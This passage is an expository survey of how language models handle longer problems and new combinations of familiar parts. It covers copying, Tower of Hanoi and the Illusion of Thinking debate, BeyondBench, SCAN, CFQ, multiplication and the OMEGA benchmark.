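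Copying shows how this can tie a model to particular lengths. Suppose the prompt contains a string of $n$ symbols, followed by $b$ tokens that introduce the copy. Counting from the start of the string, the symbol that the model needs for step $k$ is at position $k$, and the last token before the new one is at position $n+b+k-1$. The model has to look back over a distance of

$$(n+b+k-1)-k = n+b-1$$

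This distance is the same for every symbol in a string but changes with the string's length. A model trained on strings of up to 100 symbols has never had to look back more than $99+b$ tokens.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, prove that a transformer with a single layer and this type of encoding cannot copy every string of 0s and 1s up to length five. Two layers are enough in principle, but trained models also use an easier method. They find a place in the input that matches the last few symbols of the copy and write whatever came next there. This goes wrong when the input repeats itself. In 0110111, for example, 011 is followed by a 0 the first time and by a 1 the second time.

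To test whether position encoding was responsible, Wen and colleagues tried 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy starts on a new line, each symbol and its copy are a fixed number of columns apart, however long the string is. They pretrained two models with 1.4 billion parameters that differed only in position encoding, then fine-tuned both on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table shows how often the copy was perfect.

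| Encoding | Length 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

Only the encoding differed between the two models, so this is strong evidence that RoPE limited the first one. But the improvement in the table doesn't hold in every setting. A 2D-RoPE model with half as many parameters scored only 12.8% at length 4,000, and 2D-RoPE loses most of its advantage if something other than a line break separates the string from its copy.

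A model may also learn a different procedure for each length. In several studies, including Anil and colleagues' 2022 study of large language models, transformers solved new problems of the trained lengths but did not reliably solve longer ones. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, looked for the cause of this failure at lengths within the training range. Their main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 5. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0.

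They measured the smallest number of training examples that a model needed to learn the task. Let $N_n^*$ be that number for a model trained only on lists of length $n$, and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ the number for one model that learns all lengths from 2 to $L$. The *sharing factor* is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

If a model uses one procedure for every length, training on short lists also helps with long ones, and $\kappa$ is well above 1. For a small transformer that wrote out the running remainders, $\kappa$ was 0.28, meaning the single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models combined. For the LSTM, which updates a fixed-size memory after each token, $\kappa$ was well above 1 in two of the three answer formats. The models with high $\kappa$ also succeeded on longer lists than they had trained on, while those with $\kappa$ of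 1 or less did not.

Writing out intermediate steps helped the transformer in a different way, by letting it learn the task on longer lists. When it had to give the answer at once, it learned the task for lists of up to 5 numbers but not for lists of up to 10. With the running remainders written out, about 1,700 examples were enough for lists of up to 20. A transformer can only do a fixed amount of computation before each token, but it can read a result it has written and continue from there. The steps didn't make it extrapolate, since the factor of 0.28 comes from this same format. These were six-layer models trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a large model that has seen many kinds of step-by-step solutions.

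### How small errors add up

A model can know the right procedure and still fail on long problems, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Tower of Hanoi is the usual example. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first. The player has to bring the stack to the third peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move $n$ discs, the player moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

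$$M_n = 2M_{n-1}+1 = 2^n-1$$

With 10 discs, this is 1,023 moves. If each move is right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

$$S_n = p^{M_n}$$

For $p = 0.999$ and 10 discs, it is about 36%.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
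| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

In the 99% column, the accuracy of each move is the same in every row, but the success rate drops from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight. The drop would look sudden on a graph, partly because one wrong move makes the whole attempt count as a failure and partly because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A graph of the share of correct moves would be a flat line at 99%.

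In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues examined abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. They argued that a score that requires many tokens to be right at once can jump even though the accuracy of each token improves smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring is still reasonable if only a perfect solution is useful, but a sudden drop in the score is not enough to conclude that the underlying ability has suddenly disappeared.

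The formula also offers a way to check whether compounding is enough to explain a particular drop. Since $M_{n+1} = 2M_n + 1$,

$$S_{n+1} = p\,S_n^{2}$$

A model that solves 80% of five-disc puzzles should then solve about 64% with six discs, 40% with seven, 16% with eight and 3% with nine. If its success rate drops from 80% to zero with one extra disc, its accuracy per move must have fallen too. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects itself, but a reasoning model may notice a mistake before giving its final answer.

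### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known study of this kind is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple. It used puzzles because results on mathematics benchmarks had been ambiguous. Reasoning models had a larger lead over ordinary models on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one. This could be because the newer problems needed more reasoning, or because the ordinary models had less chance to see them in training. With puzzles, the researchers could change the size of a problem while keeping its rules the same.

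| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ discs to another peg | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Make $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Bring $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

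"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking on puzzles, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal.

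Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more before answering, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were far below their token limit.

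The researchers also put the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, because carrying out a procedure should take less work than discovering it. It is less surprising if the models had already learned the procedure and made mistakes applying it, since the prompt would then add nothing new. Critics pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi solution is well known, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which seems to be less familiar. Providing the procedure didn't help there either. This makes it more likely that these models had trouble following a long procedure, whether or not they had learned it beforehand.

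### Objections and replies

The most prominent criticism was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that appeared within days. Lawsen credits it mostly to the language model Claude Opus. It argues that the models ran into limits on output length rather than failing to reason.

The first version of the comment wrongly assumed that models had to write out the complete list of moves at each step of their reasoning, which would have used up the 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs, close to where accuracy collapsed. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers objected that the models did not do this. (The first version also stated five tokens per move but used ten in its formulas.) At ten tokens per move, a single list for 12 discs fits within the limit. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that, and now suggests that they chose to stop early.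 In a replication that someone posted on Twitter, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before they could have reached the token limit. With eight discs, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255, and the complete solution would have taken about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. A model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, so early wrong moves are good evidence against this explanation. The researchers also removed puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised paper.

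Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. No single answer had to be long, but the model still began to have difficulty at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at just four discs, and the copies often moved discs back and forth without making progress. With only ten attempts per size, the exact point of failure is uncertain. The results make output length an unlikely main cause, but they don't rule out compounding errors, because the model still had to get every move right.

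Some critics blamed the failures on random sampling of tokens, which can introduce an error at any point in a long solution. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% with random sampling, so random sampling was not the main cause. Errors could still have compounded, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

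Other details of the study suggest that errors compounding at a steady rate cannot fully explain the failures. The eight-disc failures suggest one error in every 40 moves. At that rate, the models would have solved the 31-move, five-disc puzzle only about 46% of the time ($0.975^{31}$), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle.

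The clearest fault in the original study concerned River Crossing. With a boat for $k$ people, $N$ pairs can cross only if

$$k \ge 4 \quad\text{or}\quad N \le 2k-1$$

The researchers used a three-person boat in puzzles with six or more pairs, which made them unsolvable, and counted every attempt as a failure. They removed these cases from the revised paper but maintain that their conclusion stands, because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude usually went wrong at around move 4.

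Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and reliably solved versions with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of the models Shojaee and colleagues tested, and not necessarily of other reasoning models.

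These results also show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly. Nobody leaves their own agent, so there is nothing to work out after the first trip, even though 100 pairs need 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, most choices lead to a dead end. Shojaee and colleagues accept that puzzles shouldn't be compared by number of moves. They suggest that the models did worse at River Crossing than at Tower of Hanoi because large versions of River Crossing are rarer on the web.

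Lawsen also objects to the Blocks World prompt, which required the shortest solution even though the simulator would have accepted any solution. Finding the shortest solution is a much harder problem. Shojaee and colleagues don't address this objection in their list of replies.

The exchange weakens the claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier. The River Crossing results partly came from impossible puzzles, and a different model solved the small versions. The Tower of Hanoi result has held up better. Several reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred moves, even though their output limits left plenty of room.

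### Generated problems of increasing size

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea more widely, using programs that generate new problems for 44 tasks, from sorting and arithmetic to sudoku and Tower of Hanoi. The benchmark checks answers by direct calculation or with a solver. If a problem has several solutions, the solver lists them all and the model can give any of them. The benchmark leaves out problems with no solution.

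The benchmark also shrinks problems whose solutions would not fit into a model's output. It reserves 15% of the token limit as a buffer and estimates 12 tokens per move for Tower of Hanoi. Models with a limit of 32,000 tokens get at most eight discs, for which the solution takes about 3,060 tokens. These precautions address two of the objections to *The Illusion of Thinking*.

The table shows some of the results for 101 models. The overall score is the mean of the three groups of tasks.

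| Model | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with tools | 83.6% | 97.3% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| o3 | 80.4% | 97.3% | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.5% | 74.8% | 46.5% | 27.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply at particular puzzle sizes. Most open models did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five discs and failed completely with six or more. If the error rate per move stayed constant, a model that solves 80% of five-disc puzzles should still solve more than 60% with six, so compounding errors alone cannot explain a drop to zero. The evidence for a sharp drop in sudoku is weaker. Models solved 80–90% of four-by-four grids and under 10% of nine-by-nine grids, but these sizes are too far apart to show whether accuracy fell suddenly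 or gradually.

Bigger problems were not always harder. In cryptarithmetic, where the solver replaces letters with digits so that a sum works out, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger puzzles of this type can provide more structure to work with. In graph colouring, where the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell gradually from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40.

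The paper also claims that models scoring over 90% on fixed benchmarks such as GSM8K score only about 50% on equivalent generated problems. But the accompanying graph compares the fixed benchmarks with the Hard group, which contains problems such as sudoku and graph colouring. These are far from equivalent to school arithmetic, so the gap is weak evidence of memorisation.

As with the ARC puzzles, a model can practise on new problems of the same type. After training on 66,000 problems from the same generators, five models improved by 27–38% on the Easy and Medium groups and by 10–15% on the Hard group, according to Srivastava and colleagues' conference slides (2026). Srivastava and colleagues count learning a general strategy from similar problems as real learning. A high score could therefore come from such practice, in which case the benchmark would not show how far the model can go beyond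 the problem sizes it practised on.

*BeyondBench* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but the percentages in its main table are for models that date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well handle longer or more complex problems before they fail.

### Copying by frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus to copy text exactly, a task that needs no planning. One test used strings of 128 to 4,095 binary symbols with a repetitive structure. Another gave the models 200 to 500 measurements from an imaginary physics experiment and asked for the same numbers as a Python list. Each range of lengths had 50 samples, and a copy counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

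All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, though every input fitted easily into their context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once). Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. Some of this decline comes from all-or-nothing scoring. A model that copies each symbol with 99.95% accuracy would reproduce a string of 2,000 symbols perfectly only 37% of the time.

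A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the length constant. Wen and colleagues repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string had 1,000, then flipped some symbols at random. The more symbols they flipped, the less repetitive the string became. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied the more irregular strings more accurately. A person reading symbol by symbol would not find repetition harder, except that they might lose their place. The result is what one would expect from a model that finds its place by matching recent symbols, and errors compounding at a fixed rate cannot explain it.

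These results are limited evidence of what the models can do at their best because of the settings used. Gemini ran with a low level of thinking, and DeepSeek and Qwen had thinking switched off. In one of the binary tests, the output limit was four tokens per symbol plus 128, which left little room for intermediate steps. A model that could number the symbols or copy them in short sections might do much better. The results are more relevant to ordinary use, where people expect a model to reproduce a list of numbers without special preparation.

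### When the model can write and run code

A model can avoid listing every move of a long solution by writing a program that prints them. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models that did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed with far fewer discs. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in training data, so a model can write it without working out the solution. Still, the result shows that a model can produce the general rule without being able to apply it step by step for hundreds of moves.

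The model writes the same few lines of code for 5 discs or 15, and the computer makes the moves without errors. A test that allows code therefore measures whether the model can find and express a procedure, while a test without code also measures whether it can carry the procedure out.

Access to tools can raise scores substantially. On *BeyondBench*, GPT-5 scored 83.6% overall with tools and 66.8% without, while GPT-5-nano, a much smaller version, scored 82.0% and 38.1%. Most of the gain came from running code, and web search added only 0.3%. The main results list GPT-5 only with tools, which puts it first. Without them, it would rank below GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

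Shojaee and colleagues defend their decision not to allow tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate without software so that the teacher can see what they understand. They also doubt that a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools. The 15-disc programs are evidence against this doubt for simple cases. For harder cases, the *BeyondBench* slides offer some support for it, since Qwen2.5-3B used tools successfully only 41.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5.

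Code does not remove every limit on length. To copy a string from the prompt with a program, the model first has to write the string into the program, which is the same copying task. It can avoid this only if the harness also supplies the string in a file that the program can read.

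## New combinations of familiar parts

Longer problems make a model repeat known steps more often. A tester can also keep problems short and combine known steps in ways that never occurred in training. *Compositional generalisation* means correctly handling new combinations of parts that the model has learned separately.

### The systematicity argument

The idea comes from an argument about minds that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. In outline:

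1. Whoever can think that the doctor visited the lawyer can also think that the lawyer visited the doctor. The ability to think one combination brings with it the ability to think its rearrangements.
2. This is what one would expect of a mind that builds thoughts from reusable parts by general rules.
3. A neural network that learns only associations could have one of these abilities without the other.
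4. So such a network is not a plausible model of the mind.

Researchers can test the third step by training a network on some combinations of words and testing it on others.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built such a test, called SCAN. A network has to translate commands in a tiny version of English, with 13 words, into sequences of six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes

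LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, "thrice" means doing an action three times, and "and" joins two sequences. Anyone who knows what each word means can work out all 20,910 commands.

Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, on some of the commands. They split the commands in several ways and tried 180 network designs on each split. The table shows the best score for each split.

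| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Those that need up to 22 actions | Those that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| New verb "jump" | "Jump" on its own, and every command without it | "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |
| New verb "turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and every command without it | "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |

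On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands solved about 93% of the rest, because the pieces of a test command had nearly always appeared in training.

The network did better on the "turn left" split than on the "jump" split because left turns are part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so LTURN appeared within longer sequences in training. JUMP appeared only on its own. The errors on the "turn left" split were still odd. In a typical run, the network made 45, all in commands that joined a plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. For example, it could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

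The network arguably had no reason to treat "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk", so Lake and Baroni added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, the network solved 38.3% of the remaining ones, and with 32 it solved 88.4%. It could therefore generalise, but it needed many more examples than the one or two that a learner using a rule would need.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues tested networks not on a new verb but on new arrangements of words that had already appeared in combination during training, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more generalisation but still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

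Later methods did much better on "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) improved the score substantially by changing the architecture. Lake and Baroni had suggested instead training a network on many small tasks with similar rules, and they did this in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. Each training task gave the words new meanings that the network had to infer from a few examples. The network made almost no errors on the new-verb split, though it still failed on the length split. This is evidence against the view that neural networks cannot be systematic, but the network needed training designed to make it so.

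### How CFQ measures the novelty of combinations

The "jump" split changes how common a word is as well as how words are combined. Every test command contains "jump", but only about a tenth of the training examples do. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to separate the two changes.

They call the individual parts of a question *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. Suppose the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". Then "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" use the same atoms in new compounds. A good split keeps atom frequencies nearly equal in the training and test sets and makes compound frequencies as different as possible.

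To measure the difference, let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test. The divergence is one minus a measure of overlap called the Chernoff coefficient:

$$D = 1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

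A small example with two question words and two verbs shows what the 0.1 does. The table has one test set and two possible training sets.

| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who … directed | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Did … produce | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Who … produced | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Did … direct | 5% | 0% | 45% |

Each question word and each verb appears in half of the questions in all three columns, so the atom divergence is zero for both training sets. For training set A, the compound divergence is

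$$1-2\,(0.45^{0.1}\times 0.05^{0.9})-2\,(0.05^{0.1}\times 0.45^{0.9})\approx 0.15$$

For training set B, the last two compounds contribute nothing to the overlap, and the result is

$$1-2\,(0.5^{0.1}\times 0.05^{0.9})\approx 0.87$$

Removing the last few examples of a compound therefore matters far more than making it rare. Keysers and colleagues chose the value to have this effect, because a model that has seen a combination even occasionally does not have to construct it from its parts alone.

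They applied the measure to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a program generated from 443 rules. The model has to translate each question, such as "Did [Dianna Rhodes]'s spouse produce [Soldier Blue]?", into a database query. The program recorded which rules went into each question, so the rules serve as atoms and groups of connected rules as compounds. Another program then built the split by adding one question at a time to the training or the test set, choosing each to bring the two divergences closer to their targets. This produced a *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) split, with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7.

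Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on random and MCD splits of CFQ, and did the same for SCAN.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The networks trained on about 96,000 questions. Their most common mistake was to leave part of the question out of the query they wrote. Given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", a network might write a query that doesn't require the spouse to be female.

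A random split of CFQ has a compound divergence of zero, so a high score on it is almost no evidence that a model can handle new combinations. Splits chosen by hand can also be weak tests. When Keysers and colleagues kept whole question patterns out of the training data, the compound divergence was only 0.005, because the pieces of those patterns still appeared in other questions. Testing on the questions with the longest queries gave a divergence of 0.176 but also changed the frequencies of single parts. The MCD split comes closer to changing only the combinations.

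Testers can also produce splits with any compound divergence up to the maximum and measure how accuracy changes. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, compared with 11–22% for differences in length. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that networks designed for compositional generalisation also lose accuracy as compound divergence rises.

One limitation of the method is that queries in the MCD test sets are still longer on average than those in training. Accuracy also varies between MCD splits, so a tester needs several. On the first split, it was between 29% and 37%, about twice the average. The largest limitation is that someone must know the rules behind every example, which is possible for generated questions but not for ordinary web text.

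### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, applied similar ideas to language models that had already learned from the web. They describe a problem as a *computation graph*, in which each point is an intermediate value and arrows lead to it from the values needed to calculate it. For 7 × 49, the graph contains these steps:

- 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
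- 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, so write 34 in front of the 3.
- The answer is 343.

The graph's depth is the length of the longest chain of steps from the input to a value, and its width is roughly the number of values the solver has to store at once.

Dziri and colleagues found that, without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers and ChatGPT solved 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero with larger numbers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on written-out steps did not help it solve those.

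Dziri and colleagues propose that the models match pieces of a new graph with pieces they have seen. The graph for 7 × 249, for example, contains all the calculations for 7 × 49 and needs only one further step, 7 × 2 + 3 = 17. To test this, they took each value in a model's working, together with everything it depended on, and counted how often the same piece appeared in the training data. Pieces from problems the model solved appeared there considerably more often than pieces from problems it got wrong.

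Matching would produce that correlation, but the general method could too, because numbers with many zeros and ones are easier to multiply that way as well as producing pieces that turn up often. Another result is harder to reconcile with the general method. Of the fine-tuned model's correct answers when multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its step-by-step training, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the working. The model must have reached those answers some other way. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had seen many such multiplications with their answers during pretraining.

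Partly correct answers can be misleading. In multiplication, the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. A model can learn these relationships and get the first and last digits right without doing the multiplication.

These scores all come from early 2023, and some newer models multiply much better. In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025), o1 correctly multiplied two five-digit numbers in all 30 trials and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 28. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 4, even though it was trained to reason at length.

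In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all the models could add. In multiplication, those that used little or no reasoning got at most about 60% of the digits right before the first error. Models did much better when they could reason at length, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones complied, so the true scores may be lower.

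Models can still reach a sharp limit when they have to combine multiplication with an unfamiliar number system. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models 50 multiplications in base 7 and allowed 32 attempts at each. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt on 6% of the three-digit problems and on 74% of the four-digit ones. Because this model is small, the result does not show where a leading model of 2026 would reach its limit.

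### OMEGA

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended such tests to competition mathematics. A program generates the problems from 40 templates in six areas, such as algebra and geometry, and calculates the answers. *OMEGA* distinguishes three kinds of generalisation, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

| Kind | A training problem | A test problem |
|---|---|---|
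| Exploratory | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular dodecagon, which has 12 sides |
| Compositional | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the real roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the words of length $n$ one can form from $n-1$ each of the letters a, b and c |

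In the exploratory tests, each template has a complexity scale, such as the number of corners of a polygon. A model trains on levels 1 and 2 and is tested on level 3. In the compositional tests, it trains on two skills only in separate problems and is tested on problems that need both. In the transformative tests, the new problems look like the training problems, but the method that worked in training becomes impractically long.

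In the transformative example, the training problem can be solved by listing cases according to how often each letter occurs. The number of cases grows with $n$, the number of letters to place, so it is much quicker to count all $3^n$ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves $3^n-3$.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on checkable answers to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with 1,000 problems for each test.

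In a post summarising the study, also called *OMEGA*, Dziri (2025) reports that accuracy on the exploratory tests rose by an average of 38 points on new problems at the trained levels and by 19 points at the next level up. The gains varied widely by subject. In logic puzzles, the model improved by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at the harder one, but in geometry it improved by 31 and only 8. Gains also disappeared quickly as problems got harder. In problems about common factors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

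On the compositional tests, the single skills improved a lot. Accuracy on rotated-polygon problems, for example, rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. For most pairs of skills, accuracy on problems that combined them rose by a few points at most, and for common factors and polynomial roots it did not rise at all. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a related one, the gain shrank, so practising mathematics in general was not enough.

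Accuracy on the transformative tests barely improved and often stayed at or near zero. The one clear gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. For matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the transformed ones from 70% to 40%. Training had apparently made the model more likely to use a method that no longer suited the problem.

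### What the compositional scores leave open

A model may score low on combined problems because it is weak at the individual skills rather than at combining them. If a problem needs two skills, and the model applies each correctly 69% of the time with independent errors, it would solve only about 48% of such problems even if it had no trouble combining the skills. Some skills were much weaker than this. Accuracy in pattern matching was still only 22% after training, which would keep the score low on any problem that depends on it. Cases where the model was good at both skills and still made no progress are stronger evidence of a failure to combine.

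A combined problem may also need something that neither skill includes. The two polynomials in the table factorise as

$$(x^2+1)(x^3-1)\quad\text{and}\quad(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

so their greatest common divisor is $x^2+1$. That factor has no real roots. A model that found the real roots of both polynomials, as it had practised, would get 1 for one and ±2 for the other, and might conclude that they have nothing in common. To solve the problem, it has to factorise fully, or extend the method for common factors from whole numbers to polynomials. A failure here may be a failure to invent that extra step.

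Later work has mostly looked for better training methods. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on combined problems works well if the model has learned the single skills first. A small Llama model trained in this order scored 36.9% on the paper's zero-shot test, while one trained directly on worked solutions to combined problems scored 10.5%. But unlike in *OMEGA*, the reinforcement learning included combined problems.

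*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used 100 of *OMEGA*'s compositional problems and counted how many a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts. The model solved 56% after supervised fine-tuning and the same share after ordinary reinforcement learning. A version that rewarded novelty reached 60%, but a difference of four problems could easily be chance. The results on 100 transformative problems are more informative. The base model already solved 42 of them, and no version of the model solved another 34, so an average over all 100 depends mainly on problems that the training could hardly affect. The base model's success on those 42 also suggests that many "transformative" problems did not require a new strategy from this model.

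*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on worked solutions that used either varied or similar strategies, then applied the same reinforcement learning in both cases. The model trained on varied solutions solved 45.4% of 500 new problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.4% for the model trained on similar ones. The test problems came from *OMEGA*'s out-of-distribution sets, but so did some of the training problems. The gain is therefore weak evidence about combinations left out of training, because the test problems were new questions of a familiar kind.

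### Human errors and unknown training data

People also make mistakes with new combinations, so requiring a perfect score from a model would be unfair. Lake and Baroni wrote in 2017 that they suspected people would have no trouble with the "jump" split, but had not tested anyone. In their 2023 paper, they tested people, who learned made-up words from a few examples and then combined them correctly about 80% of the time. Many of the errors followed simple habits, such as keeping the output in the same order as the input words.

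An imperfect score is therefore compatible with knowing the rule, and the pattern of errors matters more than the score. Someone who loses track in a long command is probably applying the rule but making a slip. That explanation fits much less well when a network can follow "turn left twice" in a command but fails on "turn left" in the same place. Human language is not fully rule-based either, as Lake and Baroni acknowledge, so an ideal speaker would not work out the meaning of every phrase from its parts alone.

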